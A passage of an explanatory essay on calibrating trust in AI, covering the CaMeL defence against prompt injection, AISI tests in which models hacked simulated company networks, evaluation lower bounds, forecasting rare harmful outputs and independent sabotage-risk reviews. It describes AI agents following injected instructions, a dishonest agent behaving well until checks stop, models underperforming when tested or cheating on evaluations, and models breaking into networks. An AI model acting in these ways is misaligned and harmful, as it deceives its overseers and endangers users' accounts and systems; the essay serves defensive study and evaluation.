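| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable partner, the four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85%. The two smaller ones adjusted much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely adjusted. Chen also found that trust recovered more slowly than it formed. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 checked almost three times as often over the next ten games as it did with a partner who had never failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as often as if it had no memory. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked equally often, on average, with and without the failure.

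Slow recovery of trust after an early failure may be reasonable. In subjective logic, the expected failure rate is about 8% after 11 good experiences and about 15% after one bad experience followed by ten good ones. A partner with one early failure therefore deserves more checking even after ten good games, though perhaps not three times as much.

The timing of failures also mattered, which the number of failures alone cannot explain. When the partner failed in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its later checks at that partner's puzzle. When the two failures came in games one and five, it aimed only 24% there. Some of the gap may come from averaging, because three of the nine games counted in the second case took place before the second failure. Chen's explanation is that a model can more easily summarise two failures in a row as "this partner is unreliable".

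Agents may also differ in how they respond to a partner's past good behaviour. In the experiments, when a partner failed twice after three good games, Claude Opus 4.6 aimed 39% of its checks at that partner's puzzle near the end of the run, compared with 55% when the failures came at the start. The early good record seems to have made it more lenient. GPT-5.1 aimed more of its checks at the partner's puzzle after late failures (92%) than after early ones (82%). A cheat would prefer to deal with Claude Opus 4.6, and could test an agent to find out which model it was facing.

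GPT-5.1 earned the most coins under every pattern of failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the fewest. When its partner sometimes failed, almost all of Gemini's deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that forcing agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is true where delay is deadly, but a personal agent can usually wait for its owner to answer, and delaying a refund request until evening does little harm.

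The evidence is also thin. Chen ran each model only five times with the reliable partner and ten times with each pattern of failures, all on simple arithmetic. Dots use a newer model that she did not test. Most importantly, the scripted partner never tried to take advantage of anyone. An agent that stops checking a reliable partner saves money when other agents are honest, but a dishonest agent could act reliably until the checks stop and then cheat.

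### Limiting what a stranger's text can do

If an agent can't reliably tell whom to trust, its designers can limit the damage from its mistakes. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL, a design that does this, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL splits the agent's work between two language models and uses ordinary software to control what they may do.

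Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice. The first model sees only this request and turns it into a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. The second model reads the invoice and returns the amount and the account number, but it can't send mail, make payments or use any other tool. If someone has hidden an instruction in the invoice to forward a bank statement, the agent doesn't forward it, because no step of the program forwards anything.

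An attacker could still change the account number. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of information came from and applies rules before each action. One rule might allow payments to accounts the user has saved but require approval for an account number taken from an email. The rules run as conventional code, so nothing written in the email can override them.

This protection makes the agent less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks involving mail, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and it had to process nearly three times as much text. It works least well when the next step depends on what a message contains. If a user asks the agent to "do what my accountant's email asks", the first model can't plan the steps because it never receives the email. Much of the help Newton got from his Dot depended on the contents of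 messages in this way.

Someone also has to write the rules. Rules that are too loose let attacks through, while rules that are too strict require so many approvals that the user stops reading the requests. The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid, so a genuine plumber can still send an inflated invoice, and a faithful summary of a dishonest review is still misleading. CaMeL also would not have stopped someone who gave orders from a user's own hijacked computer, because it treats the user's request as trustworthy.

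Whether CaMeL is worth its cost depends on what the agent can access. Suppose an average task is worth $2 to the user, one task in 1,000 involves an injection, and one injection in ten succeeds against an unprotected agent. At the rates measured on AgentDojo, CaMeL reduces the share of tasks completed by seven percentage points, which costs the user 14 cents per task, and it prevents one successful attack per 10,000 tasks. Ignoring the extra processing, it is worth using if a successful attack would cost the user more than $1,400. That threshold is lower for anyone with a large bank balance, because attackers will try harder where there is more to steal. On these numbers, a user could reasonably let an unprotected agent manage a calendar and a card with a $50 limit, but should not connect it to a savings account.

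## Frontier AI models: abilities that tests have not yet found

Restricting an agent's access protects its owner only if the owner knows roughly what the agent could do with its remaining access. Even the companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, don't know everything those models can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests these models, often before release. Its tests of whether they can break into company networks show how far a model's abilities can exceed what the testers expected.

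### Two simulated companies

AISI builds simulated networks where models can attempt attacks without harming anyone. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

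AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. A security company helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The builders of the earlier networks had left a way in for the models to find, but Zero Energy had no planted route. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised it anyway. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

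| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The models received a goal and no human help, but some other conditions made their task easier than a real attack would be. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that OpenAI's safeguards were off and that the network was small, had no real users, and had automatic protection but nobody to respond to an intrusion. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer layer.

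Twelve successes in 12 runs support a success rate of at least 78% under these conditions, at 95% confidence. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is right for the network with the mistake in it, since a larger budget or a human guide might have made the attacks faster or cheaper. But the runs can't show how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting position, or against a defender who was watching.

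The British minister for AI said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until the following year, but one solved it the first time AISI used it.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

Call a particular combination of instructions, tools and computing budget a set-up, and let S(e) be a model's success rate under set-up e. Its capability C on a task is then the highest success rate under any possible set-up, so

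C ≥ the highest S(e) among the set-ups that testers have tried.

Testers can try only a few set-ups, so a model may be able to do better than its best test result. A test therefore gives a lower bound on capability, just as a successful attack on a Go program gives only an upper bound on the resources an attack requires.

A model that passes a test can do the task under at least one set-up, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. The instructions may have been poor, the budget may have run out, or the model may have lacked a tool it needed. A model may also perform below its ability when it is tested.

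A tester can conclude little from Mythos Preview's one clear failure in April, when it could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against reading this as weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The newer version may be better, so this doesn't prove that the earlier one could have done it. But an operator who was reassured by the April failure would have had to reconsider within months.

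Successes can also be misleading. A model may find a way to get the answer without doing the task, so AISI checks its test records by hand for cheating. A model may also succeed by luck, so *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five independent attempts.

### How scores rise with effort

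The easiest part of a set-up to vary is the budget. Testers measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and usually stop the model when it has used a fixed number. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets than usual, and let them submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain from the larger budget alone:

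| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
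| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Scores on the two software tests rose little, mainly because the usual budgets for those tests were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the gain on the same two tests at about 25% when the budget rises from one million to ten million tokens.

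Letting models submit repeated answers raised their HealthBench scores by 14 points, even though giving them 600 times the usual budget changed almost nothing. When scores stop rising with budget, this shows only that a larger budget won't help, and a different method may still raise them. The 14-point gain overstates the practical benefit, however. The score credits the best answer a model gives at any point, and models often replaced a good medical answer with a worse one, so a patient who can't tell which answer is best would not benefit from the gain.

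Letting a model answer repeatedly raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points when the testers told it whether each answer was correct, and by nine when they didn't. In real use, the larger gain depends on the task providing that feedback. A programmer's tests usually provide it, because the code either runs or fails, but a user asking an obscure question about history may have no way to check the answer.

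Token budget has a large effect on how well models attack networks, a task that gives plenty of feedback. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when their budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Suppose a model solves 60 tasks in 100 with the smaller budget and would solve another eight with the larger one. Then eight of its 40 apparent failures, or one in five, are due to the smaller budget. Runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which isn't prohibitive, although a full evaluation needs many tasks and repeats.

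A fixed token budget also hides the most demanding abilities first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model completed the 20-hour attack on The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. AISI summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with an 80% success rate. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on short cyber tasks from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the best models, the horizon rose from about two hours to 14.

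In these tests, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, 200 million tokens would raise the success rate to about 41%. The rate can't rise past 100%, but *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no sign of levelling off on two simulated networks, including The Last Ones. A tester who stops while scores are still rising should report the gain per doubling as well as the last score.

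### Too little trust and too much

People may trust a model with too little work when they haven't discovered all of its abilities. A company that caps each task at 2.5 million tokens may conclude that its model can handle two-hour jobs and give longer ones to its staff, though the model might manage a 14-hour job with more tokens. The company can correct this mistake fairly easily by trying a longer job and having someone check the result.

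The same ability can make people trust a model's safeguards too much, because a developer chooses those safeguards based on what it believes the model can do. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. (OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.) But suppose, for illustration, that Sol would succeed in 5% of attacks on a certain kind of network and Astra in 95%. An attacker who makes one request would then succeed 2% of the time with Sol and 8% with Astra, a fourfold increase despite the better safeguards. Someone who assumed Astra was about as capable as Sol would think the risk had dropped to 0.4%.

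Nobody can correct this mistake by waiting, since the first clear evidence may be a successful attack. OpenAI's rules set a "Critical" threshold for models that can, among other things, carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, without waiting for clear evidence, OpenAI said Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out that level. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch, and AISI says its own results support that rating for both Astra models.

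If tests give only lower bounds, no test can rule out an ability, and a developer that acted on everything it couldn't rule out would need the strictest safeguards for every model. A workable rule therefore has to accept some evidence of absence. A developer could treat an ability as absent if the model still fails with the best available tools and several times the budget a plausible attacker would have, and its score no longer seems to be rising. AISI is developing a similar approach, which it calls "minimum informative budgets", by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model complete new tasks. The developer could still be wrong, but more likely because nobody had thought of a method that works than because the test budget was too small.

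Safeguards also take time to build, so developers have to plan them for models that don't exist yet. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, which would multiply them by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which would multiply them by 5.9. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but it could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a still faster one. AISI measured the trend with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million, the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper.

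### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers may also miss an ability that a model shows only very rarely. An evaluation might use 1,000 queries, while people send popular models billions of queries a day. If none of the 1,000 produces a harmful answer, testers can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which would still allow up to three million harmful answers in a billion queries.

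*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same 1,000 queries. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses once may produce a harmful answer on the 10,000th attempt. The paper therefore measures each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour in question. For a specific harmful answer, the researchers can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Otherwise they sample many responses and count how many show the behaviour.

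Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p, and a larger set of queries will usually contain some with a higher p than any in the test. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one query in n reaches. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest p is a rough estimate of Q(1,000), and the tenth highest is a rough estimate of Q(100). The aim is to estimate Q(1,000,000) without running a million queries.

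To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If the pattern holds, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The share of queries above the score that corresponds to Q(n) is 1/n by definition, so −log n = aψ + b. Solving for the score and converting it back gives

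ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

In practice, this means that the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the test gives Q(100) as one in a million, or 10^−6, and Q(1,000) as one in 10,000, or 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will go on doing so:

| Queries, n | Exponent | Q(n) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
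| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% | forecast |

Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would have only about a one in 6,000 chance of producing the behaviour. Over a million queries, the forecast gives about a 70% chance of seeing it at least once. Multiplying the average risk in the test by a million would give only about 16%, because roughly nine-tenths of the risk comes from queries so unusual that a test of 1,000 will typically contain none of them. Yet even the riskiest query in the million would produce the behaviour only about one time in 15. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the total risk could be high although no individual query was very dangerous.

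### How good the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tried the method on a large set of requests, written by another model, for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% in a larger test, when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000.

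The average error was larger than one might expect from these percentages, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of 3,000 or more. Most of these errors probably matter little because they concern tiny probabilities. For example, expecting one in a million when the truth is one in a billion does a developer no harm. The method also tended to err on the safe side, with 34% of its forecasts too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time and off by a factor of about 250 on average.

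In a more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of calculating the probability of one fixed sentence. Using tests in which no query had passed a 50% probability, they forecast whether any query in the larger set would, and were right 75% of the time. Their forecasts were also accurate for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, though a model's answers may not match what it would do in practice.

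The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. A developer can get fairly close to this by testing on a sample of past queries or running a small trial with real users. But people find new uses for a model as they learn what it can do, and adversaries, like KataGo's attackers, adapt to its responses. The forecast is therefore best suited to accidents and to attackers who don't adapt.

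Jones and colleagues tested the extrapolation only on sets of queries up to 1,000 times larger than the test, though they expect it to work well beyond that. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extrapolate a millionfold from ten data points and deserves much less confidence. One remedy is to keep measuring after release, so that each month's queries show the developer more of the tail and the forecast doesn't have to extrapolate as far.

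Researchers must also name a behaviour before they can measure its probability. The Good–Turing estimate, described earlier for taxis, covers kinds of failure that nobody has listed, but it doesn't show how a particular danger grows with use. Neither method would have revealed that a model could break into Zero Energy, because a break-in takes hours of work with suitable tools and doesn't show up in single answers to a sample of ordinary queries.

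### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually have less time and information than the developer. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release. A typical run took 15 hours, which left little time to use one run to improve the set-up for the next. An evaluator with longer access and the company's own test results and tools can raise the lower bound on the model's abilities and find out how hard the company tried to elicit them.

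METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has gained access in stages to evidence that the public does not see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted draft of a report on whether its models might act against the interests of the people using them. METR (2026) worked similarly on the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6.

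Reading a company's report is still a limited check, because the company decides what goes into it. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI doing AI research. METR thought an internal survey of model use provided little evidence, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse. It also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially. The report also relied heavily on unpublished tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this material, but only because Anthropic had shared it in other collaborations.

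In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

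The new access led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review the same month, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. The finding means that capability test results go out of date about twice as fast as they used to, at least for tasks of this kind.

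Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publishing it could speed up other developers. That is plausible, and the public at least knows that evidence is missing and what METR concluded from it. A veto over publication would be much worse. If evaluators wrote ten reports and the company suppressed the five critical ones, readers would see five favourable reports and no sign of disagreement. With redactions alone, they would see all ten conclusions and have to decide how far to trust the evaluator. METR has publicly criticised a company it depends on for access, which is some reason to trust it.

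Delays can weaken a report almost as much as redactions. GPT-6 Astra was already running OpenAI's Dots agents in late September, and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared in mid-November. If OpenAI had asked for a three-month delay on an assessment of GPT-6 Astra, the public would have read it after its successor had been in use for weeks.

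## Coding agents and robots: whether users can set their own trust

METR's staff can study a model for weeks, but someone who asks a coding agent for a program has only the program, the agent's report that it has finished, and perhaps ten minutes to check. In experiments, people in this position often miss faults and are no less confident when they do. Designers have tried to help by having software track the user's trust or having the machine report its chance of success. Both remedies work best for weaknesses that people already know how to detect.

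### Supervising a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each supervise a coding agent as it wrote six short functions. The agent wrote two correctly, two with an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail, and two with a hidden fault that those tests missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on once the tests passed and they were satisfied.

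They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the code met every requirement:

| Task | Hidden fault | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
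| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed status, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Timetable | Merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

Participants were most confident on the billing task, where most of them found the fault, but otherwise their confidence was a poor guide to whether their code was correct. In Lee and See's terms, it had poor resolution. On the timetable task, 11 of 12 people handed over faulty code, yet that group was more confident on average than the tags group, half of whom had fixed theirs. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions that still had a hidden fault.

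Laziness wasn't the main cause of the failures, since the participant relied on the supplied tests alone in only six of the 43. In 23, the participant made a generic check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, the participant tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In another five, the participant's own test exposed the fault but the participant misread the result, and in the remaining four the participant recognised the fault but failed to fix it. So in 34 of the 43 cases, nobody ran a check that could have revealed the fault.

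The billing task shows how specific a useful check has to be. With a cancelled charge, the program returns the right balance whether or not it ignores refunds. A $50 charge followed by a $50 refund exposes the fault, because the balance should be zero and the program returns $50.

In this study, half of the code that passed the supplied tests had hidden faults. A check that gives the same result whether or not the code is faulty leaves the chance of a fault at 50%, however often someone repeats it. If a check that catches four out of five faults finds nothing, the chance drops to about 17%.

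Participants had no reason to expect so many faults at first, since few people would use an agent whose apparently finished work was wrong half the time. One also said the tasks felt low-stakes. But even after the researchers showed them how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, their average confidence on the next hidden-fault task was almost unchanged, at 4.09 compared with 4.17 before. They did fix more hidden faults, 51% in the second round compared with 28% in the first. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second they aimed the checks better and interpreted the results better.

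Skill in Python mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while people who often delegated work to AI did no better than those who rarely did. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the fault and 5.8 when they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Those who fixed the fault also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 42%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

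An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, a single success may be enough to make people stop looking for faults.

### Following a robot through smoke

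Ten years earlier, an experiment had suggested that people will rely on a machine even after watching it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room, and it guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly.

According to GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute where Robinette worked, artificial smoke then filled the hallway outside the closed meeting room and set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. Based on those 13, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of people who would follow the robot in these conditions after seeing it perform badly is 79%.

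R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. These totals include smaller trials with other kinds of error. The five who didn't follow the robot were therefore all in the smaller trials, where 11 of 16 did. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, only an error during the emergency itself put people off. Even then, some followed the robot towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

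If those people believed they were in danger, they clearly trusted the robot too much. It is less clear that the other 26 did. The way they had come in was full of smoke, the robot was pointing to another exit, and a robot that guides people badly to a meeting room may still know where the exits are. Robinette and colleagues also considered that participants might have known they were safe, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, acknowledges that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment.

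By contrast, GTRI reports that people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes one set of simulations, in which people had to find their way through a virtual maze and could choose whether to let a robot guide them. *The Development of Overtrust*, a 2021 study, suggests that feeling in danger may increase overtrust, perhaps because following a robot lets people shift responsibility to it. That would explain the difference, but so would politeness towards a physically present robot.

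Nobody seems to have repeated the 2016 experiment directly. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, knew of only one evacuation experiment outside his own group that had tested a physical robot on people. About 12% of evacuees followed that robot's guidance. The robot was guiding a crowd, and *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people in emergencies tend to follow crowds, so this was not a failed replication. It is still a good reason not to expect everyone to follow a robot out of a real fire. The 2016 result is strong evidence only about one person alone with one robot in a staged emergency.

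### Why measures of trust disagree

Researchers measure trust mainly by asking people to rate it, or by observing whether they rely on the machine or how much they check its work. These measures often give different results, partly because each also depends on something other than trust.

People use rating scales differently, so a self-rating can be useful for comparing one person's work on different days and still be useless for comparing two people. In the coding study, participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. Those who generally gave themselves higher ratings did not spend more time or run more tests than others, but when a participant gave a higher rating than usual, they had generally checked more. Sixteen people fixed one hidden fault and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed.

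Trust ratings can even move in the wrong direction. In an experiment in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, people's ratings unexpectedly fell after a block of trials in which the robot made no errors, and rose after it had failed. Ratings may drift as people get used to a robot, regardless of how well it performs.

Reliance depends on the alternatives. A participant in a smoky corridor has few, so following the robot may reveal little about what that person thinks of it. Checking depends on cost. If q is the chance that a piece of work contains a fault, c the chance that a check would find it, and L the loss if nobody does, then a check that costs k is worthwhile only if

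q × c × L > k.

Suppose two programmers both believe that an agent's work contains a hidden fault 2% of the time. A check costs each of them $5 in time and would find half of the faults. Checking is worthwhile only if a fault would cost more than $500, so it makes sense for the one writing a payroll program but not for the one renaming holiday photos. An observer who measured trust by how often each programmer checks would wrongly conclude that the second trusts the agent more.

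In the coding study, heart rate and breathing did not differ reliably between fixed and missed faults, and eye movements gave no dependable signal either. For an employer checking whether supervision works, the best measure is simply how many known faults people find. Employers could plant faults as the researchers did, but the results would depend heavily on which faults they planted, given the range from 8% to 75%.

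### Estimating the gap while people work

People adjust their trust poorly, so software might help them do it. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that tries to do this during use. At every step, it compares H, an estimate of the user's trust, with M, an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. If H exceeds M by more than a threshold, the program diagnoses overtrust and warns the user that the chatbot can make mistakes. If M exceeds H by more than the threshold, it diagnoses undertrust and assures the user that the chatbot generally performs well. The threshold is 0.08 for hiring tasks, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for law, where the designers wanted the most sensitivity.

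The program calculates H from whether the user accepts each answer (about 85% of the weight) and from the user's ratings. It combines the two with subjective logic, the method described earlier for agents that deal with strangers.

M is harder to justify. It starts at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. After that, it changes only when a researcher labels something in the conversation as good or bad evidence and rates how serious it is. The user doesn't know about the researcher's role, which also includes planting faults in the answers.

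The program stores this evidence as three weights that add up to 1, for "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". M is the "trustworthy" weight plus half the "undecided" weight. The weights start at 0.85, 0 and 0.15, so M starts at 0.925. Under the published rules, a fault of the highest severity has weights of 0.054, 0.504 and 0.442. The program combines the two sets by multiplying each weight in one by each weight in the other. The product of "trustworthy" and "undecided", for example, counts as "trustworthy". The product of "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" is a conflict, here 0.85 × 0.504 = 0.43, and the program splits it between the two in proportion to 0.85 and 0.504. The new weights are about 0.70, 0.24 and 0.07, so M falls to about 0.73. This is almost exactly the value logged after the first planted fault in a session that Ding and colleagues trace in detail.

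The program's arithmetic is careful, but its inputs are a general test score and one person's opinion. Ding and colleagues tested it with 15 people over 144 logged steps and openly report what went wrong. Every session began in "undertrust" because people's initial trust averaged 0.66, below the benchmark score of 0.925. Under its own rules, the program should then tell users to rely on a chatbot that hasn't yet answered a question.

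The thresholds didn't work as planned either. The program would have intervened on 103 of the 144 steps. It would have intervened least often in law, even though the threshold there was stricter, because the gaps were smaller. Warnings had little effect. H stayed the same on 21 of the 26 steps with apparent overtrust and a warning but no other intervention. It also stayed the same after 16 of 25 planted faults or other drops in quality.

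Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of apparent overtrust, while an explanation that added information did so in one in four. But the program counts a correction as evidence that the chatbot is trustworthy, so a correction raises M and narrows the gap even if the user learns nothing. H also rose in three of the six cases. The result shows that the program applies its rules as written, but it isn't evidence that anyone's trust became better founded.

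A more basic problem is that M can fall only when someone notices a fault. Suppose a chatbot has an undiscovered weakness and M is 0.9, but a user who has begun to suspect a problem has an H of 0.6. The program classifies this as undertrust and prompts the user to rely on the chatbot more. It would have done the same to a player who doubted KataGo's handling of loops. Ding and colleagues propose basing the starting value on performance at the same kind of task, or making no diagnosis until there is enough evidence. The second option is safer when the task is new.

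### Machines that report their own competence

If outsiders can't estimate a machine's trustworthiness at each moment, the machine itself might be able to. It could predict the outcome of a task and compare that with the user's standard. Suppose a delivery robot simulates a trip 1,000 times and arrives within 30 minutes in 950 runs and within 20 minutes in 600. It should report 95% confidence to a customer who can wait 30 minutes and 60% to one who needs the parcel in 20. The figures differ because the customers have different deadlines, not because the robot's competence changes.

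The simulation is useful only if the real trip resembles it, so the robot also needs to estimate how similar the present situation is to those in its records. If its camera shows snow and its records contain no trips through snow, it should report that the 95% may not apply, no matter how many simulated runs produced that figure.

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested how much it helps people when a program assesses itself better. Sixteen engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, an American research company, each worked with two programs that labelled pictures of animals and vehicles, both with 80% accuracy. For each of 50 pictures, the program indicated whether it needed help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to take over.

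The programs differed in how they decided to ask. One used the probability that the image classifier gave its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used a second neural network, trained to output 1 when the classifier's label was correct and 0 when it wasn't. The first eight participants got these results on average:

| Per 50 pictures | Ordinary probability | Trained self-assessment |
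|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Takeovers when the program was right | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

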